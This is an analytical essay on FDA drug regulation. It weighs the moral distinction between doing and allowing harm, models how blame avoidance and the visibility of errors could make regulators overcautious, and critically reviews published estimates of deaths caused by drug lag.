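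Warren Quinn defended the distinction by arguing that people have a stronger right against others harming them than against others letting them come to harm, so doing harm takes more to justify. He compared this with privacy, where the police need less justification to enter a home than a neighbour does. Yet if the police break in without justification, their conduct is at least as bad as the neighbour's. Quinn thought that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily a right can be overridden. Someone can therefore accept a weight above 1 and still reject unequal blame. Even if release errors are harder to justify, an official may deserve as much blame for delaying a drug without a good reason as for approving one without a good reason.

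It is also unclear which of the two errors counts as doing harm. Under one proposed test, a person does harm if the harm would not have happened had that person never existed, and otherwise merely allows it. If the FDA had never existed, companies would have sold both the good drugs it delayed and the bad drugs it approved. By this test, the agency does harm when it delays a good drug and only allows harm when it approves a bad one, so a weight above 1 should make it *less* cautious. The test has flaws, as an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan shows. A king refuses food to his starving younger brother, who would have inherited the throne and eaten well had the king never existed. By the test, the king does harm, but he has clearly let his brother die and not killed him. Still, anyone who defends slow approval by appealing to the distinction between doing and allowing harm needs a better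 test that classifies delay as allowing harm.

Kagan's reply to James Rachels also raises a difficulty for any fixed weight. Rachels described one man who drowns his young cousin in the bath and another who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches. He thought the two men equally bad, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan objected that a factor can matter in one situation and not in another, so one pair of cases cannot settle the general question. This defends the distinction against Rachels, but by the same reasoning its defenders cannot take a weight of 5 from the case of the rescuer on the road and apply it to a drug agency.

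### Consent, trust and the cost of enforcement

Patients can disagree about risks without being wrong. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite two drugs, tamoxifen and raloxifene, that women can take to prevent breast cancer. For every 1,000 women who take them over five years, the drugs prevent seven to nine invasive breast cancers but cause blood clots in four to seven women and uterine cancer in about four. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends partly on which illness a woman fears most. *The Application Matters* argues that doctors have technical authority but should not use it to override a patient's values.

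If patients understand the risks, respect for their choices is a reason for the agency to approve more drugs. Patients with a high weight, such as those who would hate to die from a drug they chose to take, can refuse an approved drug, while patients with a weight of 1 cannot legally buy an unapproved one. Respect for choice becomes a reason for caution when the people at risk have no say or do not know about the danger, as with the children whose mothers took thalidomide.

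A second reason for caution is public trust. If an agency approves a drug that kills people, other patients may stop taking good medicines, and some of them will die. An agency should take these deaths seriously, but a regulator with a weight of 1 already has to count them as consequences, and raising the weight would count them twice. Long delays may also reduce trust, so an agency would have to measure whether caution increases or decreases trust overall, and by how much.

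A third reason to weigh harmful acts more heavily is that rules against them are easier to enforce. A court can find out who pushed a man into a river much more easily than it can question everyone who might have pulled him out. Sunstein and Vermeule accept this as a possible reason to excuse private omissions, and note that American courts are reluctant to review an agency's failure to act, partly because judges have limited capacity to do it. Ease of enforcement does not seem to explain ordinary judgments, since players in the punishment game fined actions more even when fining an omission cost less. A drug agency's delays are easier to examine because its applications are dated, but somebody would still have to estimate how many patients each delayed drug would have saved, which is harder than counting injuries. This difficulty may be a good reason to penalise officials for some errors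 and not others, but it does not affect how many deaths an agency should accept.

### A drug that kills healthy people

Suppose that for every 100,000 healthy people who took a pill, it would kill 20 of them and prevent 30 deaths from an infection. A regulator that gives deaths caused by the pill the same weight as deaths prevented would approve it. One that gives them 1.5 times the weight would be at the threshold, and one that gives them twice the weight would reject it. Whether the rejection is defensible depends on who gets the benefit, which the formula leaves out.

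In one version, the infection threatens the same healthy people who take the pill, and nobody can tell in advance whom the pill will kill or save. Taking it lowers each person's risk of death from 30 in 100,000 to 20 in 100,000. A regulator who rejects the pill to protect people from being killed makes each of them more likely to die. The right that Quinn describes belongs to the people at risk, and they have good reason to waive it.

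In the other version, the infection is harmless to healthy people but deadly to frail patients who catch it from them. The pill now kills 20 healthy people and saves 30 frail patients. A government that forced healthy people to take it would be much like the rescuer on the road. Woollard argues in *If This Is My Body* that a person's body, like anything else, truly belongs to her only if she has protection against harm that other people's actions or needs would impose on it. Compulsory pills would violate that protection. *Killing in Good Conscience*, another reply to Sunstein and Vermeule, warns that their reasoning would justify other injustices by the state as well as executions.

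Viscusi and Zeckhauser weigh harm from action and harm from delay equally (a weight of 1) within one patient's life, but even they do not conclude that an agency may impose a loss on one patient for the sake of another. When they discuss how much doctors could learn from the early use of uncertain drugs, they insist that the first patients must themselves expect to benefit. They reject the idea that one person should take a drug because the expected gain to others exceeds that person's expected loss.

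If healthy people take the pill voluntarily and understand the risk, much of the objection disappears, because they may accept a small danger for someone else's sake. Most medicines are closer to the first version, because the patient who risks the side effects is also the one who hopes to get better. For those medicines, the moral case for a weight above 1 is weak.

### Do officials apply a weight or protect themselves?

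Viscusi and Zeckhauser ran a training programme for FDA officials in the early 1980s. They asked the officials why they did not want to base decisions on their best estimate of a drug's risk when the evidence was uncertain. The most common answer was that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. This sounds like fear of blame, but a conscientious official might say the same thing because she dreaded causing birth defects, even if nobody ever found out.

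Behaviour can help distinguish the two motives. An official who sincerely applied a weight would tolerate more deaths from side effects when a drug saved more people. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suspect that the FDA instead nearly sets a maximum for *r* and a minimum for *i* separately. If the maximum were 5 percent, the agency would reject a drug that killed 6 patients in 100 and saved 60, which even someone with a weight of 9 would accept. But they admit that this picture is simplified and that outsiders cannot readily observe how the agency balances the two.

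Strzalecki describes another test. A doctor can prescribe a drug or send the patient home, but knows that a patient sent home will probably buy a different drug over the counter. A doctor who cares about drug deaths has little reason to send the patient home, because the patient will probably risk a drug death anyway. A doctor who fears lawsuits still has a reason, because the family could more easily sue over a drug the doctor prescribed than over one the patient bought. For that doctor, Strzalecki says, the weight should reflect the cost of a lawsuit, which has nothing to do with how bad the death is.

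The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in Tetlock and Boettger (1994), *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, which asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. Participants were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable for their decision. When such a drug posed a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were more likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it killed. A sincere belief that harm from action is worse could explain why they treated a drug already on sale differently, since removing it would also be an action, but it does not easily explain why feeling accountable should matter. Accountable participants did think about the problem in more complex ways, so some of their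 caution may have come from reflection, but passing the decision to someone else does not save any patients. Tetlock and Boettger conclude that loss aversion and the wish to avoid blame reinforce each other.

They are nevertheless wary of calling these choices irrational, because a choice that looks irrational within one ethical or political framework can look reasonable within another. By Baron's standard, someone who rejects a drug that would save many more people than it kills has made a mistake. By Quinn's, whether that is a mistake depends on whether the people the drug would kill had a right not to be harmed in that way, and whether they had agreed to take the risk.

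## Why would an official fear a visible error more than an invisible one?

An official who wants to avoid blame will worry most about errors that other people are likely to notice. Critics of the FDA usually say that release errors are visible and delay errors are not, but that claim combines three separate mechanisms. People can name the victims of a release error, nobody can observe what an unreleased product would have done if it had reached the market, and an official's career depends on the errors that superiors, politicians and future employers can see.

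### Who can see the error?

If an approved drug destroys a man's liver, his family knows what he took and which agency allowed it. They can sue the company, call a reporter or testify before Congress. If a man dies of heart disease while a good heart drug is under review, nobody can show that the drug would have saved him. Even if it would have saved 10 of 100 such patients, any of the 100 families might suspect that theirs was one of the ten, but none could prove it.

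People tend to care more about a named person than a statistical one, which psychologists call the *identifiable-victim effect*. Most of the research measures donations to charity, where the average effect seems to be small, so sympathy alone probably can't explain very unequal blame. Names also matter to officials because people who know they have been harmed can complain. Fiske and Tetlock (1997) argue in *Taboo Trade-offs* that when a policy helps some people and hurts others, the losers' complaints usually drown out the winners' applause, provided the losers know who they are and have lost enough to make complaining worth the effort. Families who have never heard of a delayed drug don't meet the first condition. The AIDS activists of 1988 met both, because they knew which disease was killing them and which agency they were waiting for.

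The second mechanism is that approving a drug helps create evidence that could later show the official was wrong, while holding it back creates no such evidence. Once a drug is on sale, doctors can see what happens to the people who take it, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that doctors often learn about its risks only then. The undated critique *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* therefore argues that release errors are self-correcting but delay errors are not.

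Harm from an approved drug can take years to detect. Thalidomide was on sale in Europe for about four years before researchers linked it to birth defects, even though the injuries were very unusual. If a drug caused a common problem such as heart attacks, the deaths could go unnoticed for longer. Some harmful delays also leave evidence, because another country may approve the drug first, as 43 countries did with misoprostol. The hardest delays to see involve drugs that no country ever approves, or that companies abandon because they expect the trials to cost too much. An official who fears visible errors should therefore worry more about a rare and strange side effect than about a common one, even if the common one would kill more people.

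The third mechanism depends on who can see an official's work, and when. Ten years after a delay, an economist might calculate that it caused 5,000 deaths. The error is now visible, but the reviewer may have retired. While she is still in her job, her superiors can see that she asked for another study, but they can't easily see how hard she thought about whether it was worth the wait, so she has less reason to put effort into that.

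### How much could visibility matter?

A small model can illustrate how strong the effect might be. The model does not come from the literature, and its numbers are invented.

An official must either release a product or hold it back. Let *p* be the chance that the product is good. If she releases a bad product, she expects blame *A*, which is the chance that people detect the error multiplied by how severely they would blame her. If she holds back a good product, she expects blame *D*, calculated the same way. Assume for now that she cares only about avoiding blame.

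Releasing the product brings blame only if it is bad, so the expected blame is (1 − *p*) × *A*. Holding it back brings blame only if it is good, so the expected blame is *p* × *D*. She releases the product when

(1 − *p*) × *A* < *p* × *D*

which is the same as

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *D*)

If releasing a bad product and delaying a good one would do equal harm, an official who wanted only to serve the public would release any product that was more likely to be good than bad. The right threshold is therefore a 0.5 probability that the product is good.

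Now suppose people would blame her equally severely for either error (a severity of 1), but would detect 80 percent of release errors and only 10 percent of delay errors. Then *A* is 0.8 and *D* is 0.1, so her threshold is 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. She would hold back a product with an 80 percent chance of being good, because releasing it has an expected blame of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and holding it back only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If she faced 100 such products, she would hold back about 80 good ones to stop about 20 bad ones.

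A moral objection to causing harm would have a smaller effect, unless it was very strong. An official who ignored blame but gave harm from a release error a weight *w* of 1.5 would have a threshold of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6, and would release the same product. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the weights given to the two errors, so visibility in this example has the same effect as a moral weight of 8.

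| How the official counts the two errors | Release error : delay error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| Harm from release errors counts 1.5 times as much | 1.5 : 1 | 0.60 |
| Harm from release errors counts twice as much | 2 : 1 | 0.67 |
| By blame, when people detect 80% of release errors and 10% of delay errors | 8 : 1 | 0.89 |
| By blame, with the same detection rates, when people also blame release errors 1.5 times as severely | 12 : 1 | 0.92 |

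The weight of 2 comes from Kahneman and Tversky's estimate, cited by Fiske and Tetlock, that people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. Even this weight moves the threshold much less than the assumed difference in visibility does.

Visibility can therefore matter more than omission bias, but whether it does depends on how often people actually detect each kind of error. If they detected 60 percent of release errors and 40 percent of delay errors, the ratio of the two rates would be 1.5, and visibility would have no more effect than a moral weight of 1.5 on release errors.

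The result also depends on how much the official cares about anything besides blame. Suppose she also counts damage to the public, and each error does damage of 1 on the same scale as blame. A release error then counts as 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 and a delay error as 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so her threshold falls from 0.89 to 1.8 / 2.9, or about 0.62. She would release a product with an 80 percent chance of being good. If blame mattered ten times as much to her, the totals would be 9 and 2 and the threshold about 0.82, so she would hold the product back. Unequal blame therefore makes officials far too cautious only if they care much more about blame than about the public.

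In practice, a drug reviewer can usually ask for another trial instead of approving a drug or rejecting it for good. Even a reviewer with no fear of blame would sometimes do this, because a better estimate of *p* may be worth the wait. But patients suffer most of the harm from waiting, so a reviewer who fears blame will sometimes ask for more evidence even when the delay is likely to cause more deaths than the evidence will prevent.

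### What people do when they have to play the regulator

The experiment by Tetlock and Boettger comes close to testing this. Participants played FDA officials deciding about "Carozile", a fictional drug against blood clots. Some were told the drug was banned and decided whether to let it onto the market, while others were told it was already approved and decided whether to let it stay there. The researchers also told participants that the drug's side effects would kill nobody, 100 people or 300 people, and that it would save 300, 600 or 900. Nobody could know beforehand who would die and who would be saved. Some participants judged anonymously, and others were publicly accountable for their decision.

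Participants could also avoid the decision by putting it off for up to a year or referring it to an invented body called the Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis. Accountable participants were more likely to do either. Fiske and Tetlock describe a "surge" in their interest in delay whenever a banned drug would kill 100 or 300 people, whether it would save 300, 600 or 900. The researchers had told everyone that the chance of finding a drug without side effects during the delay was virtually zero, so waiting had almost no medical purpose.

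Giving more moral weight to deaths a drug causes than to deaths it prevents could explain some of this reluctance, but the weight would have to be very high. Someone who refused a drug that killed 100 people and saved 900 would need a weight above 9. A weight of 1.5 would justify refusing only the drug that killed 300 and saved 300. Fiske and Tetlock describe the results without percentages, so we can't tell from their account how the number of lives saved affected the urge to delay.

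The experiment is good evidence that accountability can make people avoid a decision, but it is not evidence that they do so because delay errors are invisible. Participants knew exactly how many people the drug would save, and those people were as anonymous to them as the people who would die from side effects. Fiske and Tetlock report that participants did not want to be responsible for those deaths, but also did not want to deny society a drug that would save hundreds of lives. They felt that they could not win, which suggests that they expected blame for refusing the drug as well as for approving it.

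The model can explain why people who expect blame from both sides would choose to delay. Suppose the official can also put off the decision or pass it to someone else, and that doing so brings her 0.05 in blame whether the product is good or bad. With *A* at 0.8 and *D* at 0.1, she prefers this third option whenever *p* is between 0.5 and about 0.94. Now suppose people become as likely to blame her for refusing a good product as for releasing a bad one, so that *D* is also 0.8. If she had to decide, her threshold would fall to 0.5, as it should. But because she can avoid the decision, she now prefers to do so whenever *p* is between about 0.06 and 0.94.

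Blaming officials more for refusals can therefore lead them to evade decisions more often, unless they are also penalized for evasion. Under premarket approval, evasion keeps the product off the market just as a refusal would. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) write in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that critics already blame intelligence agencies for both false alarms and missed threats, even when the outcome was impossible to predict. They think this encourages symbolic gestures instead of real reform.

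Participants accepted less risk from a drug that was not yet on sale, and Tetlock and Boettger suggest this is because a change is hard to defend when it imposes losses on an identifiable group. Patients who already take a drug would know if an official took it away and could complain, while patients who might benefit from a new drug have nothing to lose yet. If this is right, fear of blame leads officials to protect whatever is already in place, including a drug that should come off the market.

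The participants only played officials in an experiment and did not risk their careers, so real officials may have decided differently. Accountability also does not always make decisions worse. *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003) reviews research in which it sometimes reduced bias, sometimes had no effect and sometimes increased it.

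### Who complains, and about what?

Political scientists had described similar behaviour among politicians before this experiment. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), R. Kent Weaver argues that politicians mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and care less about taking credit for popular ones. *Blame avoidance* means making choices to reduce the blame one expects, whether or not they serve the public best. Weaver traces it to voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. American state governors, for example, lose many votes when unemployment rises but gain few when it falls.

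Weaver lists several ways politicians try to avoid blame. They keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, hand the decision to someone else, or abandon an unpopular position and join the other side. Accountable participants in the Carozile experiment did something similar when they delayed the decision or referred it elsewhere. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), Weaver argues that politics dominated by blame tends to end in stalemate.

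But drug reviewers don't run for office, so Weaver's theory applies to them only indirectly. Congress can avoid blame by giving a painful decision to an agency. Fiske and Tetlock suggest that parties which expect to take turns in power may tacitly agree to do this, because neither wants to defend such decisions when it governs. They call agencies, commissions and courts sanctuaries from direct political accountability, and think that officials there often hide difficult trade-offs behind vague statements. A drug reviewer has less to fear than a senator if the agency does shield her, but she may have more to fear if politicians use the agency as a scapegoat when a drug goes wrong. Which better describes the FDA depends on its record of hearings and dismissals.

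The economist Clare Leaver offers a theory of officials themselves. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), she argues that even public-spirited regulators may make bad decisions to keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of the public eye. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk* (2002), an early version of the work, sets out the mechanism:

1. A regulator with a fixed term of office will need another job, so she wants to look competent.
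2. The company she regulates publicises how good or bad her decisions were, but only when they go against it. If she mistakenly favours the company, it keeps quiet.
3. She can therefore protect her reputation by favouring the company more often than she should.
4. The company knows this, which gives it a reason to go on publicising her mistakes.

Leaver tested the theory on the commissions that regulate electricity prices in American states, where terms of office vary. If the theory is right, commissioners with longer terms should worry less about their next job and be more willing to upset companies. She found that longer terms went with more frequent price reviews and lower household electricity bills. She concludes that the data fit her theory and not the rival idea of *capture*, in which companies win regulators over. This is a correlation, and states with longer terms may differ in other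 ways that affect prices.

Applied to drugs, Leaver's theory can predict too little caution, the opposite of what the critics argue. A drug company loses money when the FDA delays or rejects its product, and it knows the product better than almost anyone. If reviewers wanted only to keep companies quiet, they would approve too many drugs. Merrell tried to use this kind of pressure when it called and visited Frances Kelsey. An official who avoids complaints will be too cautious only if complaints about release errors threaten her more than complaints about delay. That may be true, since a company's complaint looks self-interested and an injured child's parents are hard to dismiss, but it doesn't follow from a dislike of complaints alone.

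The FDA faces criticism from both sides. Mendeloff's *Decision Analysis and FDA Drug Review* describes the agency as caught in a crossfire, with people who think its standards are too strict on one side. Fiske and Tetlock write that critics denounce regulators such as the FDA either as tools of business or as oppressive bureaucracies that stifle innovation.

### How reputation differs from fear of blame

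The political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes the FDA's caution to concern for its reputation. Several audiences have to trust the FDA, including doctors, patients, scientists, drug companies and Congress, and they want different things from it. Patients with a deadly disease may want speed. Doctors need to know that an approved drug is worth prescribing, and companies benefit when doctors believe this. On this account, a release error embarrasses the reviewer who signed the approval and also gives people a reason to doubt the agency's other approvals.

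Bhaskar and Carpenter (2023), in *What Should Be Clinicians' Roles in Regulatory Assessment of Prospective Interventions' Risks*, raise a similar concern about public health emergencies. They argue that the agency should consider how its decision may affect public trust, even when the evidence could justify faster review or emergency authorisation. They also warn against expressing too much confidence that a product will succeed.

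Concern for reputation and fear of blame both give officials a reason to be cautious about approval, but they lead to different predictions. If patients and politicians demanded a drug with weak evidence, an official who wanted only to minimise blame would approve it once the demands became loud enough. An agency protecting its reputation might still refuse, because scientists and doctors would think less of it for giving in. The same agency might move quickly on a well-tested drug for a disease with organised patients and no other treatment, because people following the decision would trust it less if it delayed.

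The two accounts also differ about what would happen if reviewers could no longer lose their jobs or face hostile questions. If they are cautious only because they fear for themselves, they should speed up. If the agency is protecting its reputation, much of the caution should remain, because its leaders would still enforce it.

The FDA's deadlines provide some evidence about how it responds when delay becomes visible. Its target dates come from a 1992 law under which drug companies pay the agency fees, and anyone who knows the date for a drug can see when the agency has missed it. Carpenter and his colleagues found that decisions piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in those last weeks later had more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe warnings. Reviewers probably hurried to avoid a visible delay and took a greater risk of a release error. This fits a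 model in which a deadline raises *D*, but not the idea that reviewers fear only release errors. It also fits Carpenter's account, since missing deadlines would hurt the agency's standing with companies and Congress.

Research described in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) makes it less likely that the drugs left until the last minute were simply the difficult ones. New drugs approved just before the deadline were no more likely than others to have gone to an outside advisory committee, to be the first of their kind, or to treat conditions that often put people in hospital. However, a drug can be difficult to assess in ways that these measures miss. Carpenter and Justin Grimmer also developed a mathematical model of deadline penalties in which the probability of error does not change in a straight line as the penalty grows, so doubling the penalty need not double the number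 of errors.

However, a deadline makes only lateness visible. A reviewer who rejects a good drug the day before the deadline has still met it, and the patients the drug would have saved are no easier to identify.

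## How many lives did slow drug approval cost?

Researchers have tried since the early 1970s to estimate how many patients died waiting for a drug, though nobody can identify those patients individually. Critics of the FDA still quote estimates such as 3,700 deaths from older sleeping pills and 10,000 lives a year that a heart drug could have saved. These figures began as illustrations of what one drug might have done if doctors had used it widely and well, but later writers often left out that condition. There is good evidence that Americans waited longer than people elsewhere for many useful drugs in the 1960s and 1970s. The evidence about how many died as a result is much weaker, and nobody has produced a reliable total.

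### Counting drugs in Britain and America

In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the new drugs that reached the two countries between 1962 and 1971. He wanted to measure *drug lag*, which is how much later a drug reaches patients in one country than in another, or than it could have. Britain was a good comparison because it had similar medical standards and also developed many drugs.

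The fullest account of the count is by Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, a book that the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published in 1975. They examined 180 drugs in nine areas of medicine. Of these, 82 had reached both countries by the end of 1971, 14 of them in the same year. The other 166 went to one country first or to one country only:

| | Britain | United States |
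|---|---|---|
| Drugs that arrived here first and later in the other country | 43, by 2.8 years on average | 25, by 2.4 years on average |
| Drugs available only here at the end of 1971 | 77, for 3.3 years on average | 21, for 3.2 years on average |

A "drug-year" is one year in which one drug was on sale in only one of the two countries. Britain had 376 drug-years and the United States had 127.

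These totals count a breakthrough the same as a minor variation. Each country had a similar number of cancer drugs that the other lacked, and none stood out as very good or very bad. The gap was widest for diuretics and for heart, lung and stomach drugs. Some of the missing drugs were important. Co-trimoxazole, for example, could cure some infections when other antibiotics had failed, and the United States was the 106th country to approve it, according to Wardell's 1979 article *Rx*.

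Wardell also asked specialists at British teaching hospitals what would happen if they lost certain drugs. Without beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, they expected two thirds of the patients taking them for angina (chest pain caused by heart disease) to have worse control of their pain and a fifth to have a worse outlook. These were opinions, and many of the specialists pointed out that nobody knew how any angina drug affected survival. When Wardell asked doctors in Rochester about twelve drugs that were new to American medicine, the average doctor had heard of 1.6 of them, so patients could hardly complain about missing the others.

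Wardell and Lasagna found little sign that Britain's easier approvals had killed enough people to cancel the benefit. They identified a few drugs that had harmed British patients and never reached Americans, such as ibufenac, an arthritis drug that could damage the liver, but thought the total harm was small. They also cited a study of more than 6,000 hospital patients in which treatment caused 27 deaths, only two of them from new or recent drugs. This evidence is weaker than it looks because fewer patients take new drugs, so a new drug could kill a larger share of its users than an old one and still cause fewer deaths.

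A rise in asthma deaths among young people in Britain in the 1960s is harder to dismiss. Researchers attributed it to overuse of inhalers, and Wardell and Lasagna argue that it is weak evidence about drug approval because the main suspect, isoproterenol, was an old drug. But one theory is that the deaths were caused by a stronger version of isoproterenol, which was sold in Britain and other countries with more asthma deaths. If the theory is right, Americans were safer without that version, although the FDA had not rejected it, since no company had applied to sell it in the United States.

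The timing suggests that the 1962 law contributed to the lag. Sam Kazman reports in an article for the Competitive Enterprise Institute that the FDA's average review time rose from seven months in 1962 to thirty months in 1967. Drugs that reached both the United States and Britain arrived in the United States an average of six months earlier between 1962 and 1965, but an average of fifteen months later between 1966 and 1971. But American law and politics cannot explain the delays in every country. *The drug lag issue* (1992), a literature review, reports that most studies also found long delays in Sweden and Norway, while Britain and West Germany usually had the shortest.

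The US lag behind Britain lasted at least until the late 1980s. Kaitin, Mattison and colleagues (1989), in *The drug lag*, put it at 1.9 years for both 1978 to 1982 and 1983 to 1987. By then Britain had 70 drugs that the United States lacked, and the United States had 54 that Britain lacked, so the difference in the number of drugs had shrunk but the lag had not.

### From missing drugs to deaths

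To get from a late drug to a number of deaths, a researcher has to estimate how many patients would have taken it and how many of them it would have saved. Wardell and Lasagna did this for sleeping pills. An overdose of the older kind, such as barbiturates, can easily kill. Benzodiazepines are much safer, and Britain approved one as a sleeping pill five years before the United States did. The calculation has three steps:

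1. In two years of the late 1960s, a national clearinghouse received reports of 1,514 Americans who had died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills.
2. At that rate, about 3,785 people would die in five years. Wardell and Lasagna say "at least 3,700".
3. In New Zealand, where an official poisons centre recommended the change, one benzodiazepine called nitrazepam accounted for a third of sleeping-pill use by 1971. Wardell and Lasagna infer that a similar change in the United States would have prevented a third of the deaths.

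The 3,700 figure counts everyone who died of such poisoning, and on this estimate the new pill would have saved a third of them, or about 1,230 people. Even that estimate depends on Americans using benzodiazepines, from the first day, as much as New Zealanders did in 1971, and on people at risk of an overdose switching as readily as anyone else. But Wardell and Lasagna thought that many deaths went unreported, so the true number could be higher. American doctors could already prescribe the benzodiazepines Valium and Librium, but the FDA had not approved them for sleep, and doctors who used them that way had a weaker defence if a patient sued.

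The estimate changed as others repeated it. Henninger writes in an Econlib article that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because the FDA did not clear nitrazepam until 1971. Henninger uses the total number of deaths and names the wrong drug. Flurazepam was the benzodiazepine that reached the American market as a sleeping pill in 1971, and Wardell was still complaining in 1979 that Americans could not get nitrazepam.

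The figure of 10,000 lives a year comes from an argument over beta-blockers. Donald Kennedy, then head of the FDA, defended the agency's slow approval of these drugs by saying that some of them might cause tumours, and that requiring long animal studies first had spared Americans this possible danger. Wardell replied that one beta-blocker, practolol, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if it were available and doctors used it "optimally" in heart attack patients. He gave this estimate in one sentence, without a calculation.

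The estimate depends heavily on doctors using the drug "optimally", which means finding the patients who would benefit, giving it to them and catching its side effects early. Practolol had serious side effects, including eye damage in some British patients. Wardell knew the drug was toxic, but thought doctors could keep the harm small and that patients at high risk of dying would gladly accept it.

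Kazman quotes the 10,000 figure while discussing what he describes as a ten-year delay in approving beta-blockers, from 1967 to 1976. The two numbers can't be multiplied to get a toll of 100,000 deaths, because Wardell was estimating how many lives practolol could save each year in the late 1970s. The trials showing that beta-blockers could prevent deaths after a heart attack appeared only in the mid-1970s, so doctors in 1967 had no such evidence to act on. American doctors could also prescribe another beta-blocker, propranolol, from the late 1960s, although the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973 and had still not approved it for high blood pressure in 1975. The delay probably did cause many deaths, but neither figure measures how many.

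Kazman proposes calculating the harm from delay every time the FDA approves an important drug. For the ulcer drug misoprostol, he starts with the FDA's estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 deaths a year, assumes the drug would prevent 94 percent of them, and counts the nine and a half months of review. This gives about 7,400 to 14,900 deaths, which he reports as 8,000 to 15,000. For the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, he starts with the 700,000 Americans hospitalized with a heart attack each year. About 9 percent die there, and the drug had reduced such deaths by 18 percent, so it could save about 11,000 people a year, or 22,000 over a two-year review.

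Both calculations assume that every suitable patient would get the drug. Kazman admits that misoprostol might never reach everyone, and that few patients would have taken it in its first months on sale. He replies that the review delayed all of its use by nine and a half months, so the number of lives lost depends on how many people eventually took it. He is right, but his figures still need to be adjusted for that eventual level of use. If one patient in five eventually took misoprostol, the estimate would fall to between 1,500 and 3,000. He also attributes deaths to the entire review period, although some of that time was unavoidable.

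Also, a delay causes deaths only if the drug works as well as people expect. Critics were furious in 1987 when an FDA committee voted against TPA, a newer clot-dissolving drug, because it wanted evidence that patients lived longer. The committee was also worried about strokes. Kazman criticises the decision, but mentions in a note that a later study cast doubt on whether TPA was better than the older drug streptokinase.

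### What did the 1962 law cost?

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman examined whether patients had gained or lost from the 1962 law as a whole. He used *consumer surplus*, the difference between what buyers would pay for something and what they actually pay. If a patient would pay $30 for a drug that costs $10, her surplus is $20, and she loses it if the law keeps the drug off the market. If the drug is useless and only advertising would have persuaded her to buy it, the law saves her $10. Peltzman added up both effects across the market, and also used experts' evaluations of which drugs worked.

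Peltzman found that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of him in a libertarian magazine, puts the loss at $300 million to $400 million a year. He also found that the law had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the share of new drugs that did not work.

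Peltzman states his main result in dollars, and his best-known figure for deaths comes from a thought experiment. Wardell and Lasagna report his estimate that a two-year delay in the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have led to 13,000 deaths and $2 billion in losses. No such delay happened, because those drugs arrived before the 1962 law. Peltzman used the example to show how much a country could lose if it delayed the next major drug.

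He also compared this risk with the danger of another thalidomide. According to Reason (1973), he estimated that two more years of testing would be worth about $100 million if it prevented a typical drug disaster, but would cost about $1 billion if it delayed a typical major innovation. He thought the innovation was at least as likely as the disaster. He did not convert this into a yearly cost, because such events are too rare to predict. The estimates are based on lost earnings and treatment costs, which leave out most of what makes an early death or a severe birth defect terrible.

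One objection to Peltzman's main result is that it relies on what people were willing to pay for drugs. Congress passed the law because it believed that doctors and patients could not tell good drugs from heavily advertised bad ones. If Congress was right, sales before 1962 are a poor measure of how much the drugs helped. Peltzman's expert evaluations partly address this objection, but only to the extent that the experts had good evidence.

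The FDA also objected that new drugs had become scarcer worldwide because scientists had used up the existing stock of basic knowledge, in which case the law would not be responsible for the whole decline. Wardell called this preposterous because scientific understanding was growing quickly. His comparison with Britain supports him for some diseases, since new heart and lung drugs kept appearing there while few reached American patients. The comparison may even understate the loss, because the American market was so large that higher costs there might make a company abandon a drug altogether, and then no patient in any country would get it.

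The law also had benefits that Peltzman's results make easy to overlook. Wardell and Lasagna harshly criticized the FDA, but they credited Congress with eliminating untested new medicines and bringing drug advertising under control. They described totally ineffective medicines as historical curiosities. Proper trials also help doctors decide which patients should take an effective drug. Wardell thought it was reasonable to require proof that drugs work, and blamed the problems on how the FDA's reviewers applied the requirement.

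Economists still build on Peltzman's approach. Mulligan (2022) applies it to recent evidence in *Peltzman Revisited* and argues that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. A pandemic vaccine is an extreme case because so many people need it at once. The harm from a month's delay can therefore vary enormously between products, which is a reason to distrust any average.

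### What happened when reviews became faster?

According to Wardell, government auditors found in 1979 that the FDA took an average of 34 months to approve a new drug, although the law gave it six. Congress addressed this in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), the law behind the agency's target dates, which also uses companies' fees to pay for more reviewers. Between 1993 and 2003, the median approval time fell from 22 months to about 12 for standard drugs, and from 14 months to about 6 for drugs the FDA gave priority.

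PDUFA is the closest thing to a test of what faster approval does. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs under the act saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs that turned out to be dangerous. On these figures, the benefit was at least three times the harm.

However, Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic gain from earlier sales and converted it into an equivalent number of years of life, rather than counting patients who lived longer. The result therefore depends on how well sales reflect a drug's benefits, which is also the weak point in Peltzman's method.

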